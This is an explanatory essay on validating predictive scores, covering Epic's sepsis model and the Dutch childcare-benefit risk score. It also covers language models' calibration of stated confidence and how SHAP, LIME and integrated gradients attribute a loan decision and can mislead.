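*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the score on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these hospitalisations (7%). The AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, and calibration was poor. With alerts set at a score of 6 or more, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%) and produced alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations,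 only about one in eight of which involved sepsis. It did identify 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, which is probably the best measure of what it added to their existing care.

In Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic disputed the findings, saying the researchers had picked a low threshold and ignored the tuning that hospitals need to do before deployment. The low threshold doesn't explain the result, because a higher one would have produced fewer false alerts but caught none of the missed cases, and the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Tuning might have helped more.

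Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes to define sepsis, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Hospitals enter billing codes to get paid, so the codes are an example of a recorded proxy for the real outcome.

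Later studies suggest that Michigan was not an outlier. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65. Its heterogeneity index was 99.7%, meaning almost all the variation between results reflected real differences between settings rather than chance. The pooled figure is therefore a poor guide to how the model will perform at any one hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROCs across external validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, which is strong.

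Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of model that hospitals can adjust using their own historical data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. The new version did better than the old one at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score threshold at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

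| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged encounters with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

At these thresholds, a score of 30 would set off an alert at Michigan or Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than it intended. The table also shows the effect of the base rate. The score ranked encounters best at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of flagged encounters involved sepsis there than at Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

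The second version also shows that the same score can rest on different amounts of data. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. In Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases fell into this category, so the model had no reliable score for those patients before sepsis began.

These results may somewhat overstate the model's performance. The researchers defined suspected infection partly by whether clinicians had ordered antibiotics and cultures, and an alert may prompt a clinician to order both. The model could then appear to have predicted a suspected infection that was recorded partly because of its own alert. Wong and colleagues acknowledge the problem but found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version was introduced, which makes a large effect less likely. As of August 2025, 95 healthcare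 organisations were using the second version, and more than 100 were still using the first.

### The Dutch childcare-benefit scores

From 2013, the Dutch tax authorities used a risk score to decide which applications for childcare benefits to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how it worked, drawing largely on a July 2020 report by the Dutch Data Protection Authority. The developers compared past applications that officials had classed as correct with others classed as incorrect, and the model used several dozen risk factors. Each factor that applied to a new application added one or more points, and the total was the risk score. The system automatically approved low-scoring applications and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant. The authorities suspended the family's payments during the review.

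The civil servant received no information about why an application had scored highly. One of the factors in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch government told Amnesty International that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rejected this, and the government's claim seems wrong, since an input that adds points to a risk score is a risk factor in the ordinary sense.

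A score of this kind ranks applications, and a high total meant that an application resembled others that officials had classed as incorrect. An incorrect application was not necessarily fraudulent, since a parent might have forgotten a signature or paid a contribution late. A high score could therefore justify at most a second look at the paperwork. But the civil servant who reviewed the application could label the parent a fraudster however minor the error, and the authorities could then demand back tens of thousands of euros. If a parent labelled this way owed more than €3,000, the authorities also recorded deliberate intent or gross negligence by default, without checking.

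The records used to train the model may also have been biased. If officials had checked some groups more closely than others, they would have found more of those groups' mistakes, and a model trained on those records would have given higher scores to people like them.

A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the injustice to the families was unprecedented, and the Cabinet resigned the following month. The Cabinet admitted that the tax authorities had been more likely to investigate parents with non-Dutch or dual nationality. The score was only part of the scandal, which Amnesty International attributes to a combination of causes, including harsh rules and unjustified accusations. Because the score was a sum of points, it would have been easy to show the reviewer a list of them. The list would have shown that citizenship counted, but not whether the application contained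 an error.

### How well language models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

A deployer that uses a language model to review cases can ask the model how confident it is, but the resulting number is produced differently from a credit score. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the number is just more generated text, because training has taught the model how people express confidence but not how often they are right. That may be too strong, since *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites research suggesting that models compute a confidence signal while producing the answer, and that this signal accounts for some of the variation in the stated figure. However, the same paper reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, express near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are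 right.

Larger models vary a great deal. For ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer to each and the probability that it was correct. The researchers wrote the questions themselves and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. Some questions required spatial reasoning or precise calculation, some asked for a specific word from a well-known book, and some were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

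Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation, but recent models did not always do well, since Flash-Lite was among the newest Google models tested.

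These scores partly reflect how many questions a model got right, so they don't measure calibration alone. In a direct comparison of average confidence with accuracy, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

A harder task produced the opposite error, overconfidence. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. The model assigned a probability to each and then attempted them all. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average stated probability was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by assigning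 0.5 to every problem.

The stated probabilities were still useful as a ranking. The AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 0.75, compared with 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, these figures are imprecise. The setup also favoured overconfidence, because the model chose the problems itself, and choosing tasks that look promising tends to favour those whose chances have been overestimated. A similar bias is likely when a deployer uses a model to pick out cases worth attention.

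The two studies used different models and very different tasks, so neither would help a lender much in predicting how reliable a model's "90%" will be on loan applications. The lender would also need to know what the 90% refers to. "90% confidence" in a recommendation to decline the applicant might mean that she will probably default, or that the lender's policy clearly requires a decline. If her risk of default is 0.18, only the second could be true.

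A deployer can calibrate a model's stated confidence without access to its internals, much as developers calibrate a credit model. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* mentions temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by a constant chosen on held-out cases. Deployers often can't see a commercial model's raw outputs, but they can record the confidence it states for each answer and check how often the answers at each level were right. They would need to repeat this check after changing the model, the prompt or the kind of case, since even an informative self-assessment can get worse when conditions change.

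### Checks a deployer can run on its own past cases

The deployer should first ask the provider which outcome the score gives the probability of, over what period and in which population. To check the score, it then needs past cases with the score staff saw at the time, since a score recalculated later may include information that wasn't available when they made the decision. The cases must also be old enough for the outcome to be known, so a twelve-month default score can't be checked on six-month-old loans.

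The most useful first check is to compare predicted and observed outcomes at each level of the score. If defaults really were half as common among the lender's customers as in the training data, and nothing else differed, the results might look like this:

| Score | Loans | Defaults predicted | Defaults observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1,000 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.06 | 1,000 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 1,000 | 100 | 51 |

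The score overstates the risk about twofold at every level, which suggests that the base rate has changed. If only one level were badly off, the lender would look for a different cause. The ECE in this table is only about 0.03, but when outcomes are rare, a small absolute gap can be a large relative error, so the table is a better guide than the ECE alone.

The table has no row for 0.18 because the lender has no outcomes for the applicants it declined. It could buy data on how they repaid other lenders, though people who found credit elsewhere may not be typical, or it could approve a small random sample of applicants just above the threshold. By the lender's own figures, it would lose about 30,000 on 100 loans at a score of 0.18 if the score is right, and earn about 12,000 if the true risk is 0.095. The possible loss may be worth accepting to find out whether the lender is turning away good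 customers every day.

The deployer should run the same comparison separately for each group that matters to it and show the number of cases beside each rate, because twenty loans to a small group are rarely enough to draw a conclusion. It should also compare the model's Brier score with the score from giving everyone the base rate. Alcarva's logistic regression appears not to beat that baseline.

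Next, the deployer should count errors at the threshold it actually uses and in the units that staff deal with. The review *Transforming sepsis management* notes that, for clinical alerts, an AUROC alone gives little indication of how many false alarms staff will face. The Epic model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and Wong and colleagues' 2026 results differ greatly depending on whether one counts hospital stays or individual scores. In Michigan, 13% of the stays that the model flagged involved sepsis, but only about 2% of the individual scores above the threshold came in the four hours before sepsis began. A nurse deciding whether to respond immediately needs the second figure.

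Measuring predictive multiplicity requires retraining the model, which a deployer usually can't do. It can ask the provider to retrain the model several times with different random seeds and report what share of the deployer's past decisions would have changed. If the share is 1%, the deployer can have a person review those cases. If it is 20%, many applicants fall on one side of the threshold or the other because of training choices that had nothing to do with them.

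## Feature attributions: how they are calculated

Feature attributions show which inputs raised the applicant's score to 0.18. The calculation starts from a model f, a case x and a reference input x′. It produces a signed contribution φᵢ for each of the d inputs, and in most methods the contributions add up to the difference between the two outputs:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

In the loan example, x is the declined applicant, x′ is the applicant with neither risk factor, and the difference is 0.14.

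The equation fixes the total but not how to divide it. Giving the whole 0.14 to the missed payment would satisfy it, and so would giving the missed payment 0.20 and utilisation −0.06. Each method therefore needs a further rule for dividing the total. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, argues that every such rule rests on assumptions that users need to know to interpret the numbers.

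### The Shapley formula

SHAP takes its rule from a 1953 result by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley on how to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to a model's inputs under the name SHAP. Let N be the set of all d inputs, and let v(S) be the model's output when only the inputs in the set S are present. The contribution of input i is

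φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The second bracket is the change in the output when input i joins the inputs already present. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The contribution is therefore the average change that an input makes when it is added, over every order in which the inputs could be added.

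With two inputs there are only two orders. For now, an absent input takes the reference applicant's value.

| Order | Score at each step | High utilisation adds | Missed payment adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation first | 0.04, 0.06, 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Missed payment first | 0.04, 0.10, 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Average | | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The averages add up to 0.14, which accounts for the whole rise from 0.04 to 0.18.

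The order matters because the two facts interact. High utilisation alone adds 0.02 and a missed payment alone adds 0.06. A further 0.06 is added only when an applicant has both, and the Shapley rule splits it equally between them. So 0.03 of the +0.05 shown for utilisation depends on the missed payment, which the officer can't tell from the number. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presents "SHAP interaction values", which separate the effect of each fact alone from the effect of the combination. Here they would be 0.02 for utilisation, 0.06 for the missed payment and 0.06 for the combination.

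Lundberg and Lee justify the rule by proving that it is the only additive one with three properties: local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy means that the contributions plus the starting output equal the model's actual output. Missingness means that an absent input gets a contribution of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that an input has at least as large an effect in every combination, its contribution cannot fall. The proof takes v(S) as given, so it doesn't show what the output should be when some inputs are absent.

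### What "absent" means

Most models can't produce a score when an input is blank, so the software has to fill in a value. The calculation above took missing values from one reference applicant. Lundberg and Lee instead define v(S) as the model's average output given the known inputs, so the starting point, where no inputs are known, is the average score in some population.

There are two common ways to take that average. Suppose that of every 100 borrowers in the lender's training data, 60 had neither risk factor, 8 had only high utilisation, 8 had only a missed payment and 24 had both. The borrowers' average score is 0.08. Now suppose we know only that the applicant has high utilisation.

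The interventional version fills in her payment record from the whole population, in which 32% missed a payment. This gives 0.68 × 0.06 + 0.32 × 0.18, or about 0.098. The conditional version uses only borrowers who also had high utilisation, 24 out of 32 of whom missed a payment. This gives 0.25 × 0.06 + 0.75 × 0.18 = 0.15. The conditional figure is higher because knowing about her utilisation makes a missed payment more likely. Repeating the calculation for the other order and averaging gives these contributions:

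| Version | Starting score | High utilisation | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reference applicant | 0.04 | +0.050 | +0.090 |
| Interventional | 0.08 | +0.036 | +0.064 |
| Conditional | 0.08 | +0.045 | +0.055 |

All three rows are correct calculations for the same applicant and the same model. The interventional and conditional versions would give the same attributions if the inputs were independent.

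Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's inputs by their contributions under each method. They then replaced up to ten inputs with their population averages, one at a time, in the order of each ranking. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is expected, because in a linear model like theirs, an input's interventional contribution is the amount by which the raw output falls when that input is set to its average.

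In their other experiment, Chen and colleagues simulated patients' responses to a drug using 40 genes out of 1,000, and the conditional version identified more of the 40 than the interventional version did. The model had tended to pick one gene from each group of related genes, and the conditional version spread the credit across the group. This is useful to a biologist looking for genes to study, but less useful to a loan officer, because the conditional version can credit an input that the model never uses. The interventional version is usually the better choice for explaining what produced a particular score, although it may query the model about combinations of inputs that rarely occur together.

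### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

The exact formula uses the model's output for every combination of present and absent inputs. Twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, and each may require averaging the model's output over many borrowers.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates the contributions from a sample of combinations. It works with any model that the software can query. For each combination z, the software records the model's output and then fits the formula

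g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

where zᵢ is 1 if input i is present and 0 if it is absent. The fit is a weighted regression. If |z| is the number of inputs present, the weight is

(d − 1) / [ C(d, |z|) × |z| × (d − |z|) ]

where C(d, |z|) is the number of combinations of that size. Combinations with very few or nearly all of the inputs get the most weight. The weight is infinite when all the inputs are absent or all are present, so the formula has to match the model exactly in those two cases.

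In the loan example, these two cases fix the starting score at 0.04 and the total of the contributions at 0.14. The regression then divides that total to fit the other two scores as closely as possible, which again gives contributions of 0.05 and 0.09. But the fitted formula predicts a score of 0.09 for an applicant with high utilisation alone, while the model gives her 0.06. So even exact contributions for one applicant are a poor way to predict another's score.

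The regression would produce exact Shapley values if it used every combination, but in practice it uses a sample, so the results contain sampling error. KernelSHAP also normally fills in absent inputs as if they were independent of the present ones, so it approximates the interventional version.

Many models for tabular data are tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, a faster method for these models that uses the structure of the trees to avoid working through every combination of inputs separately. Its computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of trees times the number of leaves times the square of the depth. For a kidney-disease model with 333 inputs, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) estimated that general-purpose methods would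 have needed almost two days of processor time for the basic explanations alone.

TreeSHAP is exact in that it has no sampling error, but someone still has to choose what it means for a feature to be "absent". One version uses a background dataset and gives interventional contributions. The other follows the branches of each tree and uses the number of training cases that went down each branch. In the current documentation for the SHAP software library, the default setting for this choice is "auto". According to an older edition, the software follows the branches if the user provides no background dataset, and 100 to 1,000 background cases are recommended otherwise. A provider could therefore change the contributions that staff see just by leaving out the background dataset. The provider should record the settings and library version with each explanation, because the library is still being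 developed and SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list a new version in May.

### Why the contributions may not be percentages

A loan officer may see +1.11 beside the missed payment instead of +0.09. By default, the SHAP library explains a tree model's raw output. For a yes-or-no outcome in XGBoost, a popular library for building tree ensembles, that output is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. In log-odds, the four loan scores are −3.18, −2.75, −2.20 and −1.52. Applying the Shapley rule to these numbers, with the same reference applicant, gives:

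| | In probability | In log-odds | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | +0.09 | +1.11 | × 3.03 |
| High utilisation | +0.05 | +0.55 | × 1.74 |
| Total | +0.14 | +1.66 | × 5.27 |

An officer who read +1.11 as percentage points would conclude that the missed payment hardly mattered, when it contributed nine points. If she read +0.55 as 55 points, she would think that utilisation had decided the outcome by itself. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) observe in *Quality Without Usefulness* that SHAP output requires a statistical literacy that domain experts, decision makers and regulators typically lack.

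Log-odds do not convert to percentage points at a fixed rate. Adding 1.11 to the log-odds raises a risk of 4% to about 11%, and a risk of 50% to about 75%. Changing the unit can also change how inputs compare. The missed payment's contribution is twice that of utilisation in log-odds, but 1.8 times in probability.

The simplest solution is to calculate contributions to the probability directly, which the SHAP library offers as an option. If the lender recalibrates its scores after the model has run, the contributions need to explain the recalibrated score, or they won't add up to the score shown on the screen.

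### LIME

LIME answers a slightly different question: what simple model behaves most like the complex one near this case? Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of a case x as

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

G is a family of simple models, such as linear ones. L measures how badly a simple model g matches the complex model f near x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. LIME picks the g with the lowest total, in four steps:

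1. Perturb the case by making many variants of it with some of its features removed.
2. Query the model for its output on each variant.
3. Weight each variant z by its nearness to the original, using π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ controls how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a simple model to the weighted outputs, usually a linear one with a limited number of features. Its coefficients are the attributions.

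The loan applicant has only three possible variants. Suppose the weights are 1 for her own file, a half for each file with one risk factor removed, and a quarter for the file with both removed. The best-fitting linear model attributes 0.06 to high utilisation and 0.10 to the missed payment. These add up to 0.16 instead of 0.14, and the model estimates her own risk as 0.173 instead of 0.18. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for using rule-of-thumb weights of this kind, because the results can lack local accuracy or consistency. KernelSHAP is essentially LIME without the complexity penalty and with weights that restore these properties.

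The result also depends on how LIME defines "near". If the weights fell off very steeply, the coefficients would approach 0.08 and 0.12, the changes from removing each fact from her own file. With equal weights, they would be 0.05 and 0.09.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may fit badly if the complex model is highly non-linear even near the case. They suggest measuring the fit on the perturbed variants and showing it to the user. This seems worthwhile, because a table of coefficients doesn't show whether the fit is good.

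A rough fit can still help find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished online messages about Christianity from those about atheism with 94% accuracy on test data. For one message, the explanation highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism category. The classifier relied on a quirk of the dataset that wouldn't carry over to other messages.

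### Integrated gradients for neural networks

Neural networks allow another approach, because developers can calculate how quickly the output changes as each input changes. Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from the reference input to the case and averages this rate of change along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the case. Software usually approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps, according to Sarpong and Commey. The exact contributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), because summing the small changes along the line gives the total change.

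Suppose a network produced the four loan scores using 0.04 + 0.02u + 0.06m + 0.06um, where u stands for high utilisation and m for a missed payment. As u and m rise together from 0 to 1, the score's rate of change with respect to u goes from 0.02 to 0.08 and averages 0.05. Its rate of change with respect to m goes from 0.06 to 0.12 and averages 0.09. These averages match the Shapley values, but a network with the same four scores and different values in between could give a different split. The split can therefore depend on scores for impossible inputs, such as half a missed payment. The method suits inputs that vary smoothly, but not decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps.

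### One decision or the whole model

All the calculations so far are local, meaning each explains one case. A global importance ranking describes the model across many cases. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues produce one by averaging the size of each input's contribution, ignoring its sign, across all the cases.

For the 100 borrowers described above, with the applicant who has neither risk factor as the reference, the contributions are:

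| Borrowers | Number | High utilisation | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither risk factor | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| High utilisation only | 8 | +0.02 | 0 |
| Missed payment only | 8 | 0 | +0.06 |
| Both | 24 | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Average size | 100 | 0.014 | 0.026 |

Missed payments are almost twice as important globally. Yet they contribute nothing to the scores of 68 of the 100 borrowers, who have the same clean record as the reference applicant. If a lender with a stricter threshold declined someone for high utilisation alone, and staff took their reasons from the global ranking, they would tell her that the main reason was a missed payment she never had. (Compared with an average borrower, her clean record would lower her score.)

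In a model of death risk built on data from 14,407 people, Lundberg and colleagues found that some medical measurements had low global importance but a very large effect on the predicted risk for a few individuals. Global importance is an average, so it hides such effects when few people have an unusual value.

The ICO's *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information* prioritises local explanations because affected people need to understand the decisions made about them. It also recommends global explanations, partly because they help developers check the system's fairness and safety.

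### A linear scorecard

Some models need none of this machinery. A linear scorecard, such as a logistic regression, is one of them. The lender could use

raw score = −3.2 + 0.6 × high utilisation + 1.1 × missed payment

where each fact counts as 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. The logistic function turns the four possible raw scores into risks of 0.04, 0.07, 0.11 and 0.18. With the threshold at 0.12, this scorecard would make the same decision as the lender's model for every applicant.

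Each input contributes its weight times its difference from the reference, wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). If the reference is an applicant with neither risk factor, the contributions are the weights, 0.6 and 1.1. If it is the average of the training population, in which 32% had high utilisation and 32% had missed a payment, they are 0.41 and 0.75. There is no need to average over the orders in which inputs could be added, because a missed payment adds 1.1 to the raw score whatever the applicant's utilisation. Anyone who has the weights and the reference can check the figures by hand.

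Even in a scorecard, contributions are in log-odds, so the same contribution can change the risk by different amounts. A missed payment raises the risk by about 7 percentage points for someone without high utilisation and by about 11 for someone with it.

A readable model can still give an inaccurate picture of the world. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues simulated a health outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the relationship with body mass index more curved, a linear model put more weight on irrelevant inputs. Its weights still described exactly how the model worked, but they became a worse guide to what caused the outcome. In the same paper, tree ensembles predicted better than linear models on all three medical datasets.

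The ICO nevertheless argues that interpretable models can perform very well if developers prepare the data carefully, and warns that tools such as SHAP and LIME often only approximate an opaque model. It also notes that a model with thousands of inputs is hard to follow even if it is linear. A lender choosing between a scorecard and a tree ensemble can test both on its own past loans. If the ensemble is barely more accurate, the lender gains little by using it, and has to choose a reference, a version of SHAP and a unit before it can tell an applicant what raised her score.

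## Feature attributions: how they mislead and how to test them

In the worked example, the loan officer sees +0.09 beside the missed payment and +0.05 beside high utilisation. Both figures are correct for this model and this reference, but she can still misread them. For instance, she might assume that the missed payment is the main reason whatever reference is used, or subtract 0.05 to predict what would happen if the applicant paid down her card.

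### The main reason depends on the reference

The figures above compare the applicant with someone who has neither risk factor. The lender could instead compare her with someone who has missed a payment but doesn't have high utilisation, and whose risk is 0.10. Because both people missed a payment, the missed payment contributes nothing to the difference between them, and utilisation contributes all 0.08 of it. Changing the comparison therefore changes the leading reason, even with the same model and applicant.

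| Reference | Reference score | High utilisation | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither risk factor | 0.04 | +0.050 | +0.090 |
| Missed payment only | 0.10 | +0.080 | 0 |
| High utilisation only | 0.06 | 0 | +0.120 |
| All borrowers | 0.08 | +0.036 | +0.064 |
| Borrowers below the threshold | 0.048 | +0.048 | +0.084 |

The last two rows use the interventional version of SHAP and the 100 borrowers from the previous section, 76 of whom score below the threshold.

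When the reference is a whole population, the comparison is with its average score, and *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that there may be no case with that average. Here the borrowers' average is 0.08, but the model never gives anyone that score, so the "average borrower" an officer might picture doesn't exist.

Defenders of SHAP reply that the reference is part of the question. *The Explanation Game* (2019) proposes that users start by stating a contrast, such as "Why did this applicant score higher than the people we approve?", and then choose references to match. That question corresponds to the last row of the table. This is a good reply to the charge that the numbers are arbitrary, because each row gives the correct answer to a different question. But it helps an officer only if the screen states the reference as well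 as the "+0.09".

*RelShap* (2026) reports that the choice of reference data hardly matters as long as its distribution matches that of the training data. This doesn't conflict with the table, because *RelShap* covers the choice between a training set and the full dataset it came from. A lender that switches from all borrowers to those below the threshold changes the population.

The contributions also depend on how the model scores people unlike the applicant. Suppose the provider refits the model, and the risk for people with neither risk factor falls from 0.04 to 0.02, while the other three scores stay the same. With that group as the reference, the applicant's contributions rise to 0.06 and 0.10, even though her own score is still 0.18 and removing either fact would change it by as much as before. *VARSHAP* (2025) found this kind of sensitivity in simulated data and cites it as a reason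 to use the more local method it proposes. Whether the sensitivity is a fault depends on the question. If the lender wants to know why she scores higher than people with neither risk factor, the contributions should rise, because that gap has grown from 0.14 to 0.16.

### A contribution is not the effect of a change

Suppose the applicant asks whether she would get the loan if she paid down her card. The officer subtracts utilisation's 0.05 from 0.18, gets 0.13, and tells her she would still be above the threshold. But without high utilisation the model gives her 0.10, so the lender would approve her. The subtraction gives the wrong answer because 0.05 is the average of 0.02 and 0.08, and only the 0.08 applies to her, since she has a missed payment.

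A contribution of zero can mislead even more. When the baseline is the person who has only a missed payment, the applicant's missed payment contributes 0. Yet removing it would lower her risk from 0.18 to 0.06, the biggest reduction that removing either fact could achieve. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes a real case in which researchers studying cancer trials concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trials' survival results.

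Even the correct answer of 0.10 describes only the model, not her ability to repay. Sarpong and Commey note that most attribution methods measure associations relative to the chosen reference. Treating these associations as causal effects requires assumptions that researchers rarely state about how the data arose.

An input can contribute heavily to a model's prediction without causing the outcome. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi (2026) trained models to predict remission using data from 233 patients after weight-loss surgery. One input was the patient's current HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, but a low HbA1c is also part of the definition of remission. A large contribution from this input would therefore not show a doctor how to bring about remission. Weight regain was among the most important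 inputs, but the researchers recorded it at the same time as remission, and they acknowledge that their design cannot show which came first.

### Correlated inputs and proxies

Of the 32 borrowers with high utilisation, 24 had also missed a payment. To see what this correlation does to SHAP, consider a different model that ignores utilisation altogether. It gives a risk of 0.15 to anyone with a missed payment and 0.05 to everyone else, so the borrowers' average is 0.082. An applicant with both risk factors would get these contributions:

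| Version of SHAP | High utilisation | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | +0.0680 |
| Conditional | +0.0215 | +0.0465 |

Because high utilisation makes a missed payment more likely, the conditional version assigns nearly a third of the difference to utilisation, even though the model doesn't use it. If an applicant paid down her card because of that figure, her score would stay the same.

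The interventional version avoids this error but may run the model on impossible combinations of inputs. If the inputs include both the number of missed payments and the months since the last one, the software may have the model predict the risk for someone who has never missed a payment but missed one two months ago. The model was trained on no such cases, so its prediction may be meaningless, but it still affects the contributions.

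Correlation also allows a model to discriminate without using a protected characteristic. In a variant of the example with the same numbers, the model's only input is whether the applicant lives in a certain district, and "belongs to an ethnic minority" replaces "high utilisation". Three-quarters of minority applicants live in the district, compared with about 12% of other applicants. With a threshold of 0.12, the lender declines everyone in the district, and so declines minority applicants more than six times as often as others. The list of attributions shows only the district, at +0.068, which accurately describes the model's inputs but leaves out ethnicity.

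The conditional version would show a contribution for ethnicity, but only if someone added ethnicity to the data for the calculation. A more direct check is to compare scores and decisions between groups, which also requires data on ethnicity. *Task 3*, the ICO's guidance on building explainable systems, suggests another check, in which a lender that uses GPS location to assess credit risk has to record what the location is supposed to indicate about the applicant. If nobody at the lender can say, the input may well be a proxy. A developer can also make attributions look harmless when the model is not. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Pliatsika and colleagues, 2025) shows that the way a developer encodes age or race changes how important that feature appears under SHAP.

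### What the impossibility theorems prove

A better choice of reference would fix some of these problems, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove that its benefits are limited. Their theorems apply to attribution methods that are "complete" and "linear", including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the reference output. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's contribution depends only on its own function.

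Suppose a model's only input is utilisation, now measured as a percentage, and an applicant at 80% has a risk of 0.18 when the average is 0.08. Any complete method must attribute the whole difference, +0.10, to utilisation. In one model, the risk might rise steadily with utilisation, so that paying down to 70% would reduce it to 0.15. In another, the risk might peak at 70%, so that paying down to that level would increase it to 0.20. The contribution is +0.10 in both models, so the applicant can't use it to decide whether to pay down her card.

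With many inputs, the theorems need two assumptions. The first is that the input can take a continuous range of values, and that the reference includes some values outside the range the user is asking about. (Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof also extends to inputs with more than a few separate values.) The second is that the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way further off, as moderately large neural networks can. Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the applicant and any number, some model of that type has exactly that behaviour and gives the input exactly that number as its contribution.

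It follows that no rule for reading the contributions can guarantee better results than guessing. Suppose an officer uses them to judge whether increasing an input would raise or lower the score. Let sensitivity be her worst-case chance of being right when it would raise the score, and specificity her worst-case chance of being right when it would lower it. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

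Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The guarantee covers every model of the given type, including very odd ones, so the theorem doesn't show that contributions are useless for a typical model. If the model is known to be linear, the contributions show the direction of each effect. If the lender has required that the risk never falls as utilisation rises, the officer knows the direction from that requirement and doesn't need the contribution. The theorem doesn't cover the worked example, because its two inputs are yes-or-no facts, but subtracting 0.05 still gave the wrong decision there.

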